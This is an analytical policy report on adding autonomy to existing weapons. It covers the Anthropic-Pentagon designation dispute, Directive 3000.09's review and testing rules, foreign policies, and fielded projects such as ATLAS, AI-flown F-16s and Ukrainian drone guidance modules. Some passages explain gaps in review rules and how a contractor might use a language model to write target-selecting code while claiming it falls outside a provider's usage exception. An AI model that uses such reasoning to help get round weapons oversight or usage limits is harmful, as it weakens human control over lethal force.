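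Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, worried that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The ruling may make it harder for any provider to negotiate a limit on upgrades. A company that asked for a clause against increasing a missile's range would also be restricting a function the Pentagon considers necessary. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against domestic providers whose restrictions conflict with operational requirements.

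On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample.

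Until a court or the Pentagon lifts the FASCSA designation, a manufacturer may not use Claude for any upgrade in its Pentagon work, whether it is replacing an obsolete processor or writing software that chooses targets. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. The manufacturer can still use Claude in work for other customers, under the public usage policy.

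### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but ruled out three uses, including directing autonomous weapons. The contract language it published bans using its AI to independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on rules the government wrote, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published.

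Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other Pentagon vendors "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. His January order covers every contract for AI services, so the Google and xAI agreements should contain the "any lawful use" language. A contract can still include limits alongside that language, as OpenAI's does.

The terms these companies have made public don't mention modifying, upgrading or sustaining weapons. Neither does Lin's account of the negotiations, although Anthropic and the Pentagon traded drafts for three months. An unpublished contract may include a clause on upgrades. But the known disagreements were all about what the military would do with the models, and neither side seems to have asked how much a contractor could change a missile using them.

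### Which upgrades a negotiated contract would allow

The table shows how the five missile jobs would probably be treated under three sets of terms, assuming that no supply-chain designation applies. The entries are inferences from the wording of the terms. The middle column assumes a contract that the Pentagon never signed, which would allow every lawful use apart from Anthropic's two exceptions.

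| Job | Anthropic's public usage policy | Contract with Anthropic's two exceptions | "Any lawful use" contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical processor | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Misfire repair | Depends on the repair | Allowed | Allowed |
| 15 per cent more range | Banned | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| Miss distance cut from 10 metres to 3 | Banned | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
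| Software that chooses targets | Banned | Disputed | Allowed if lawful |

The middle column changes so much because a contract of this kind restricts a use, not the engineering that leads up to it. The manufacturer could double the missile's range, or improve its accuracy every year for a decade, without bringing it closer to the exception for autonomous weapons, because the operator would still select the target. An upgrade that let the missile choose its own target would immediately raise the question of whether the exception applies, even if it added no range or accuracy.

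Even then, the answer would depend on what Claude does in the project. Anthropic said it was concerned that current models are not reliable enough "to be used in fully autonomous weapons". If Claude ran inside the missile and picked the targets, the exception would plainly apply. But an engineer might instead use Claude to write an ordinary program that picks the targets. Claude would not run in the missile, and colleagues could review and test the program before the missile flew, as they would any other flight software.

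The manufacturer would say that it had used Claude for programming, not for autonomous warfare. Anthropic could reply that the program has no other purpose. The manufacturer's argument is stronger if the exception exists because Claude is unreliable, and weaker if Anthropic also objects to helping build such weapons. OpenAI's ban on "directing" autonomous weapons could lead to the same dispute, but its wording favours the manufacturer slightly more, since someone who writes a program doesn't ordinarily direct the weapon that runs it.

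A block upgrade would make the exception harder to apply. If all five jobs shared one codebase, the manufacturer could use the model for four of them but not for the fifth, and some code would serve both the permitted jobs and the prohibited one. For instance, software that recognises a target from its shape can help a missile hit the object its operator selected, and is also a large part of what the missile would need to select a target itself.

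Under an "any lawful use" contract with no exceptions, the provider has no say in whether the new software makes the missile a different weapon or who must approve it. The law and the Pentagon's own rules determine both.

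## When do defence ministries treat added autonomy as a new weapon?

For the Pentagon, added autonomy matters most when it lets a weapon choose its own targets, so a few lines of software can matter more than an expensive new seeker. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires *senior review*, the approval of top Pentagon officials, for certain autonomous weapons. It explicitly covers those made by modifying older weapons. The directive replaced a 2012 version. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

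### Who chooses the target

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions AI, so a program that picks targets makes a missile autonomous whether or not the missile runs an AI model, and whether a person or a language model wrote the program.

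A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets by itself, draw an operator's attention to them, decide when to fire and steer itself onto the target at the end of its flight (*terminal guidance*). Cutting the example missile's typical miss from 10 metres to 3 leaves it semi-autonomous, however sophisticated the new software is, because the operator still decides what it should hit. Software that takes over choosing the target makes the missile autonomous, even if it flies no better than before.

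An operator may also select a group of targets, but the Department of Defense defines such a group narrowly, so that it can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Suppose the manufacturer's new software lets an operator order the missile to attack any tank of a given model within a certain area. Under the directive, the missile selects the target because the operator has chosen only a type, though the manufacturer might argue that the operator chose the target.

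Missiles that start searching for their target only after launch are harder to classify. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only what the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. The 15 per cent increase in range could matter because a longer flight usually gives the intended target more time to move away and something else more time to take its place. Even if engineers leave the seeker unchanged, the armed forces might need new procedures to keep the missile's semi-autonomous classification.

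### Which modifications need senior review

The Department of Defense requires senior review of any autonomous weapon that has not already been through it, unless an exemption applies. This expressly includes autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system". The rule has no minimum size or cost, so a missile made autonomous needs review even if it keeps its old airframe, motor and warhead. The requirement also covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a manufacturer cannot avoid review by making target selection an optional setting.

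Once senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon, the threshold for another review is higher. A modified version needs one if any of five things "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the new version falls outside the scope of their approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which it is intended to operate
- its intended targets
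- the countermeasures that an enemy is expected to use

For example, suppose officials had approved an autonomous missile for use against warships in the open sea. A version for attacking lorries in towns would almost certainly need a new review, since both the targets and the surroundings would be different. A version with better defences against decoys might need one too, if engineers had rewritten much of the recognition software to deal with the enemy's new decoys. Range, speed and explosive power are not on the list, so a new motor would lead to a review only indirectly, for instance if it took the missile into an environment the officials had not considered.

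The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Arming a surveillance drone, or giving an unguided bomb a seeker that homes on a chosen target, brings it under the directive's rules on design and testing. If the operator still selects every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review.

### The flow chart and its exemptions

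The Department of Defense provides a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed weapon or modification needs senior review. The project follows the ordinary acquisition rules if an earlier approval covers the system or if the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. It also follows those rules if it meets any of three other exemptions. Otherwise, senior officials review the weapon, and if they reject it, the department may not develop or field it.

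The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

1. **Semi-autonomous weapons**, provided that they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. **Supervised defences for people.** These weapons select their own targets to protect a manned installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, from sudden or massed attacks.
3. **Supervised defences for drones.** These do the same for remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
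4. **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons**, such as jammers, when they are used against equipment.

In both defensive exemptions, the weapon may select only *materiel* (equipment, not people), and an operator must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

Three of these exemptions cover weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon is therefore most cautious about autonomy in weapons meant for attack or that select people as targets. An upgrade that lets a warship's gun fire at incoming missiles on its own needs no senior review if the crew can stop it, but the same software in a gun meant for attack would need one. The example missile's new software fits none of the exemptions because the missile is a lethal offensive weapon.

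An exemption applies only while the weapon stays within its terms. Commanders must ensure that their forces do not use or modify the weapon outside those terms without specific approval. Moving a defensive gun to an offensive role could therefore require senior review even if the gun itself were unchanged.

### Two approvals and a waiver

A weapon that needs senior review must be approved before *formal development* and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

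Before development, the officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that they intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. The officials also look at risks to people and objects that are not targets, plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want evidence that the weapon works as planned in realistic conditions. Its makers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

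In a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point that follows the early work on the technology. In smaller programmes, it starts after a preliminary design review. Engineers may therefore write and try out target-selection software before anyone has to approve it. A language model could contribute most of its code during that period. If an AI provider asked the manufacturer for proof of senior approval then, the document might not yet be required.

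Software updates to old weapons fit this timetable poorly, since a small update might never have a preliminary design review. The approval before fielding is harder to skip because the Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use through any acquisition route, including a prototype project.

Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. As worded, though, the waiver applies only to senior review, so the duties to test the weapon and check that it is lawful, set out elsewhere in the directive, would remain.

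### When a software change requires new tests

The directive's separate rule on testing covers far more upgrades, and applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, "any further changes" must undergo suitable testing to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. DOT&E, the testing office, directs this work.

How much testing a change needs depends on the system's *operating states* and its *state transition matrix*. An operating state is the condition a system is in at a given moment, as recorded in its software. A state transition matrix is a table of the moves the system can make from one state to another. A hypothetical air-defence gun, for example, might have four states.

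| From | To standby | To tracking | To waiting for permission | To firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes | No | No |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Waiting for permission | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Firing | Yes | Yes | No | – |

The gun must wait for an operator's permission before it can start firing. Suppose engineers add a fifth state, a low-power mode to save the battery. The directive requires testers to examine how the gun behaves in that mode.

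A different upgrade might add no states and change only one entry in the matrix, so that the gun can go straight from tracking to firing without a decision by the operator. The Department of Defense warns that changes to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system, because a new path between existing states can affect everything that follows.

The same change would make the gun autonomous but might not lead to senior review. If the gun protected a manned base from incoming missiles and its crew could stop it, the exemption for supervised defences would apply. The engineers might then have to retest the entire gun without needing the three officials' approval.

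The matrix can also miss changes in how the gun behaves. New recognition software could change which objects the gun tracks without changing any entry in the matrix. The directive probably covers this case, because it requires tests of "revised" operating states as well as new ones, but someone has to notice that the tracking state now works differently.

This rule requires testing for all five missile jobs, even swapping in an identical processor, assuming the missile has passed its initial tests. The misfire repair deserves particular care because it may change the conditions for moving from waiting to firing. Only the software that chooses targets would clearly need senior review.

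### Where the rule is weakest

The two main definitions can overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile could meet both definitions if its software were able to choose targets but the armed forces planned to use it only against targets chosen by an operator. The flow chart settles such cases by intended use, exempting a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. A manufacturer could therefore install the ability to choose targets years before anyone proposed to use it.

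Considering intention makes sense because many homing missiles will follow whatever their seeker detects, and a test based only on capability might require senior officials to review many familiar weapons. Training manuals, operating procedures and the design of the controls also provide evidence of intention. But intention is easier to change than hardware. For a missile with dormant target-selection software, the main safeguard is the commander's duty to seek approval before using it in a new way.

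The word "substantially" is also open to interpretation, though the directive gives some guidance by linking it to the scope of the earlier approval. A new class of frigate is probably within that scope if officials approved the missile for use against "warships", but may not be if they listed three classes by name. A broadly worded approval therefore spares the manufacturer later reviews.

Each update is compared with the version that officials approved, not with the latest release. In principle, this stops a manufacturer from avoiding review by splitting a large change into small ones, because ten updates that each alter the algorithm slightly may add up to a substantial change. Someone has to keep a record of the approved version and compare each update with it, which is hard when the baseline keeps changing, as it has on the B-52.

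The Pentagon uses a different threshold for safety reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. A Pentagon release, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the armed services must not repeat such a review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". This test is based on risk, whereas the one in Directive 3000.09 is based on how different the weapon has become. An update that removed half of a missile's permitted targets would change its target set considerably but might create no new risk, so it would pass more easily under the risk test. That test would also require someone to judge the risk before knowing whether a review was necessary.

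The armed service or agency that runs a programme decides whether its weapon needs senior review and, if so, must submit it. Under the directive, acquisition rules must require programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. No outsider automatically checks the decision, and the service or agency has an interest in avoiding delay. Lawyers and testers may notice a mistake during their own work, but neither is responsible for ruling on exemptions.

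### Has the Pentagon held any reviews?

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had gone through senior review in the directive's first seven years. This is poor evidence of what has happened since, because the statement came before the 2023 revision, the war in Ukraine and the recent growth in military AI. The directive does not require the Pentagon to announce its reviews, and some of the weapons concerned may well be secret.

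An absence of reviews could mean that no one had proposed a weapon that needed one. It could also mean that programmes had designed their weapons to fit an exemption, which would show that the rule influenced engineers, or that they had classified autonomous weapons as exempt when they should have been reviewed. The number of reviews alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If that is accurate, none of the AI then in use made a weapon autonomous. But the statement doesn't show how many reviews, if any, had taken place under the directive, because it describes only AI in service. The directive also covers ordinary software, and it requires the first approval before a weapon reaches the forces.

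Some of the most important military AI may not count as a weapon. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* noted that, as the Washington Post has reported, American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to a program that suggests targets to human planners. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Under that approach, a software update at headquarters could require review even if the missiles stayed the same. This would close a gap, because a missile counts as semi-autonomous only if a person chose its target, and distant software may have made that choice instead. It would also make the baseline much harder to define, because a kill chain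 changes whenever someone connects a new sensor.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. IANS reported that the revised version had not appeared by late September. The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it.

The memorandum gives little guidance on what the new version should say, and does not mention the definitions, the exemptions or the five kinds of change that lead to a new review. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and for consistency with the administration's wider policy. That policy favours faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. The Pentagon could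 cite the aim of faster adoption to shorten senior review, or the requirements for reliability and control to keep it.

A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, suggested that the update might radically change the American approach. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would mitigate the risks of a rapid rewrite if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of completely rewriting them, pointing to disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

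The 2023 revision is a reason for caution about such predictions. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He also stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Pentagon can therefore build weapons that choose their own targets without rewriting the directive, as long as its senior officials approve them. A rewrite would matter more if it widened the exemptions or removed one of the two approvals, because fewer upgrades would then reach those officials.

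The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, its guidance on how forces decide what to attack, in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, and says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The doctrine does not replace Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon that starts an attack while a person only watches would normally be autonomous, and would need senior review unless an exemption applied.

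Demand for such weapons is likely to grow. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes building and sustaining large numbers of unmanned systems. If their software changes often, the Pentagon will have to decide much more frequently whether an earlier approval covers an update.

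The presidential memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. A slow project, such as a missile upgrade, might receive its first approval under one edition and reach the fielding review under another, with different definitions or exemptions. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by stating which edition applies to projects already under way.

The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend for their missions. Companies also may not "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. These provisions would clearly cover a model running inside a missile, but it is less clear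 whether they cover a coding assistant in the manufacturer's office, because soldiers do not depend on it during a mission.

### How Britain and France draw the line

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a British Ministry of Defence policy statement from June 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The example missile with its new software might meet this standard if commanders restricted where, when and against what it could be used. The standard applies equally to new and modified weapons. Unlike the American policy, the statement does not list changes that require another approval.

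In a 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, drew the line at a higher level of autonomy than the Pentagon does. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it described as able to change their own operating rules and act without any assessment by military commanders, but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. A missile that selected its targets according to fixed rules would probably be acceptable under the French opinion, although the Pentagon would call it autonomous and require senior review. The difference is partly in vocabulary, because American officials could approve the same missile. But an American engineer would worry most about the point at which software starts selecting targets, which comes earlier than a French engineer's main concern, software that rewrites its own rules.

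International negotiators have not agreed on a common line. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a proposed requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack, IANS reported, citing The Washington Post. Under the document, compliance with international law still requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, the stages at which engineers would add autonomy to an existing missile.

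## How has autonomy been added to weapons already in service?

In four recent projects on armoured vehicles, fighter jets and small attack drones, engineers automated how a weapon moves, aims or looks for targets. The makers and owners of the weapons in three of these projects say a person still chooses what to attack. In the fourth, the US Air Force's announcement of its latest fighter tests does not make clear whether a person does. Most public information about these projects comes from the companies and armed forces behind them. A project that let software choose targets might well stay secret, so these four cannot show how rare such projects are.

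*Autonomy in movement* is the ability to fly, drive or steer without a person at the controls. *Autonomy in targeting* is the ability to choose what to attack. An airliner on autopilot has only autonomy in movement. A gun fixed to a ship's deck can have autonomy in targeting if its software selects the targets. Only autonomy in targeting can trigger the Pentagon's senior review.

Finding possible targets is a separate step from choosing one, but software that only suggests targets still influences which ones a person considers.

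### ATLAS, a targeting aid for armoured vehicles

The crew of an American Abrams tank does most of its work by hand. The commander and gunner turn their sensors until they spot a target, choose the ammunition, measure the distance with a laser and fire, then repeat this for the next target. Crews have worked essentially this way for 40 years, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020).

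The US Army began ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, to help crews find and aim at targets faster, and showed reporters a prototype on 28 October 2020. A sensor constantly scans the surroundings, and software picks out possible threats and lists their images on a touchscreen. When a crew member touches an image, the gun turns towards that threat and the software recommends ammunition. The crew member can accept the recommendation, change it or break off the engagement, and still has to pull the trigger to fire.

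The crew therefore still chooses the target with ATLAS, but now largely from a list that software has compiled. A crew in a hurry may consider only the targets on that list. Thompson (2020) claimed in an Army video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, that crews could engage three targets in the time they normally need for one. The Army published no test results to support this, and officials at the demonstration declined to say how much faster the system was. About 40 soldiers had tried it by then, mostly in virtual reality. Breaking Defense (2020) explained that the Army was collecting their opinions and had not yet reached formal developmental testing.

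The Army did not settle whether ATLAS was an upgrade or part of a new weapon. It had mounted the prototype on a stand-in vehicle that could represent a future tank or, in C4ISRNET's words, a "retrofit of current vehicles". Similar technology has since reached vehicles in service. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that BAE Systems was preparing in December 2025 to try its own AI target recognition on Bradley fighting vehicles and a newer armoured carrier at two Army exercises.

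Most of what is publicly known about review comes from a dispute in early 2019, when the Army invited companies to contribute ideas. Its notice described a system to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand. After the news site Quartz ran a story about tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines", the defence secretary's office suggested the Army revise the notice, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). One Army official told Defense One that the ability to identify and engage targets did not mean putting a machine "in a position to kill anybody".

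The Army then added a paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed. In it, the Army said that the project remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that it would evaluate every use of machine learning against the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards. The Army left the original wording unchanged, as Gizmodo noted, so the notice still described a system that would "engage" targets.

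Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Defense One that the directive was unclear about what counts as an autonomous weapon and that he could not tell whether ATLAS would be fully autonomous. In the 2020 prototype, a person had to select each target and fire, which resolved much of that question. By then the Army had also changed "Automated" to "Aided" in the system's name. Public accounts from 2019 and 2020 include no result of the promised evaluation.

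### AI pilots on the F-16

In an ordinary F-16, the pilot flies the aircraft and decides what to attack. The Air Force has given AI control of the flying in two projects. The first uses the X-62A VISTA, a single, heavily modified F-16D that test pilots have used for experiments for decades. The second, Project VENOM, is run jointly with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and converts six standard F-16Cs.

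The VENOM jets carry a kit that lets an *AI agent*, a program that makes its own flying decisions, take over when the pilot flips a switch. The first three aircraft arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024 and the last in April 2025 (The Aviationist, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, 2026). Flights began in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one of the jets in July (DVIDS, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026).

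DARPA's programme manager said that the team had automated the controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software" (DARPA, 2026). An inspector who compared only the core software against a baseline would find no difference, although the aircraft can now fly under an AI agent's control.

The X-62A has gone further in combat manoeuvres. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reported that an AI agent carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet during eight flights in April 2026. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated data. The figures come from the Air Force and from *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release by Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor. Neither gave the number of failed attempts, so a success rate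 cannot be calculated.

An intercept in these tests meant manoeuvring into position against the other aircraft. In the Air Force's own account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler wrote that the agent used the sensor data to direct the X-62A towards its target, a T-38, but did not say who had designated the target. Who designates the target hardly matters in a test against one known aircraft, but it would matter a great deal if the jet were armed and had several aircraft in view. On the VENOM flights, a pilot always sits in the cockpit and can start or stop the algorithms.

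Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, flew in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024. According to VOA, after an hour he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said that humans would always oversee their use. But an hour of skilful manoeuvring shows little about whether an AI can judge targets well, for example by telling an enemy fighter from an airliner.

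The Air Force calls the VENOM aircraft "modified test platforms", a category separate from both upgraded and new fighters. That label may change, because DARPA presents the project as proof that the military can convert standard aircraft from its operational fleet. The Air Force requested nearly $50 million for VENOM in its 2024 budget and just under $17 million for 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16*. Forces News, citing Military Times, put the expected total at about $120 million over five years. That would be $20 million for each of the six jets, but the project also aims to produce software for other aircraft.

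The reviews the Air Force has described concern flight safety. Engineers spent months on ground tests and checked that the modified jets were airworthy. A second X-62A programme in April 2026 tested rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its operators. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA mentions senior review under Directive 3000.09 in its accounts, though software that only flies the aircraft would not need that review anyway.

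### A guidance module for Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian forces attack vehicles and troops with *first-person-view drones*, small, cheap aircraft that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. The pilot finds and chooses the target, then flies the drone into it. Jamming or a hill can cut the radio link in the last seconds, often causing the drone to miss.

A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module called TFL-1 that flies a drone the last 500 metres or so once the pilot has locked onto a target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described a test without explosives in which the pilot selected a moving car, let go of the control stick and watched the drone follow it. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the module's AI is very different from the kind behind Claude. A company that supplies language models would therefore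 be more likely to encounter such a project through an engineer's coding questions than through a model running inside the drone.

The pilot still chooses the target when a drone has the module, but can't reconsider after the link fails. 24 Kanal's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* reported that the pilot can correct the aim or pick another point until then, after which the drone continues alone. A drone that might have crashed harmlessly without the module may now complete the attack even if a civilian car has pulled up beside the target.

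Guidance software can also make the pilot's choice less exact. In The Telegraph India's *'No way without AI'*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a comparable system, which its makers had trained to recognise vehicles such as cars and motorcycles. When he marked a point from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusted to the car. This helps when there is one car on the road, but if there are several, the system could adjust to one he did not mean.

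Azhnyuk has put the module's price at $50 to $100, according to UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів*, which summarizes a Le Monde report. In September 2025, the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy priced a complete drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, then about $450, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

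Company figures suggest that the module makes hits two to four times as frequent and adds roughly 10 per cent to the cost, but Defence Matters found no published independent test data. Users reported mixed results to Le Monde. A drone operator in military intelligence said that all ten of his launches had hit, including some against vehicles hidden where ordinary drones lose their signal. The Nemesis brigade confirmed ten successes in 20 launches and was unsure about the rest. Its ordinary drones already succeeded about half the time, so these launches show no clear gain.

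The fourfold gain at the higher end of the company's claim can't hold everywhere. According to a pilot in the Nemesis brigade, other units succeed in 30 to 35 per cent of their attacks. Even a perfect module could only about triple that rate and double the brigade's own. A fourfold gain is possible where units would most want the module, in places where jamming or terrain makes ordinary drones succeed less than a quarter of the time.

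The Fourth Law's module began as an add-on. In July 2026, the Ukrainian state approved a drone with the module already fitted, the Kolibri 10 Advance from TAF Industries, for military use and public purchase. DroneXL (2026) described this as a move from retrofit kits to a certified drone in the state catalogue. With the module built in, the pilot still chose the target.

By the time of Le Monde's report, the Ukrainian defence ministry had also certified the module itself, and about 20 brigades were using it. Public accounts of these approvals do not show what officials examined, or whether they considered how the drone behaves after it loses contact.

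### A module that also finds targets

In October 2026, TAF Industries announced AURA AI, another module for the same Kolibri drone, from the Estonian-Ukrainian company DOD Solution. Previously, the pilot had to spot every target on the video feed. The module detects possible targets, draws a rectangle around each one and recognises different types of vehicle, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. Once the pilot confirms an attack, the drone homes in on the target by itself, even if it loses the link to the pilot.

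As with TFL-1, the pilot still makes the final choice, but AURA also takes over part of the search. A TAF manager said it points out targets that a pilot "might otherwise miss". That is useful when the video is poor, though a rectangle around the wrong vehicle could mislead a tired pilot.

TAF described the work as integrating a module into its existing drone, not as a new weapon. The company said two Ukrainian brigades had tested the combination successfully in combat, but did not say how many flights or hits they recorded. The drone with AURA fitted was already on sale to military units. The announcement mentioned no new state approval after the one in July, so it is unclear whether officials assessed the automatic search separately.

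Ukraine has said that a human must make every decision to strike. DroneXL's reporting suggests that Ukraine takes this rule most seriously for long-range drones, which spend hours over areas where civilians live. But Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refused to in defence, because software decides in microseconds and people may need minutes or days. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

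### Do size, price or labels predict who controls the targets?

The table separates the tasks that the four projects automated. It leaves out the makers' performance claims, which nobody has tested independently in public.

| Project | Reported cost | Who finds targets | Who chooses | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Not published | Software and crew | Crew | Aims the gun, but does not fire |
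| AI-flown F-16s | About $120 million for VENOM, from press reports | Sensor tracked the target in the X-62A tests | Not stated for those tests | Flies the aircraft |
| TFL-1 | $50 to $100 per module, from the maker | Pilot | Pilot | Flies the drone into the target |
| AURA AI | Not published | Software and pilot | Pilot | Flies the drone into the target |

The price of an autonomy upgrade is a poor guide to how much control people keep over the weapon. The Air Force is spending millions on each VENOM jet and keeps a pilot aboard who can stop the software, while a module that costs less than a pair of good shoes can leave nobody able to stop an attack. Even products with similar purposes differ widely in cost. In July 2025, the software company Auterion won a $50 million Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 drone kits that track targets and resist jamming, according to *FT*, Euromaidan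 Press' summary of a Financial Times report. That is about $1,500 per kit, although the contract may have paid for more than the kits.

A weapon's size doesn't predict what its software does either. ATLAS is for armoured vehicles and the Kolibri carries at most four kilograms, yet in both cases software suggests targets and a person picks one. TFL-1 and AURA fit the same small drone, but only AURA searches for targets.

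Labels tend to reflect how an owner buys or presents a system. For example, Ukraine's approval of a complete drone did not give TFL-1 more control over targets, and the word "test" in the Air Force's label does not limit what an AI agent may later learn to do in an F-16.

The more informative questions are which decision the software has taken over and whether a person can still reverse it. With AURA, the pilot's confirmation is the only step between the software's suggestions and an attack. If engineers removed that step and let the software pick from its own list, the drone would become autonomous under the American definition, though its name would stay the same and its price would barely change.

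## When does a modified weapon need a new legal review?

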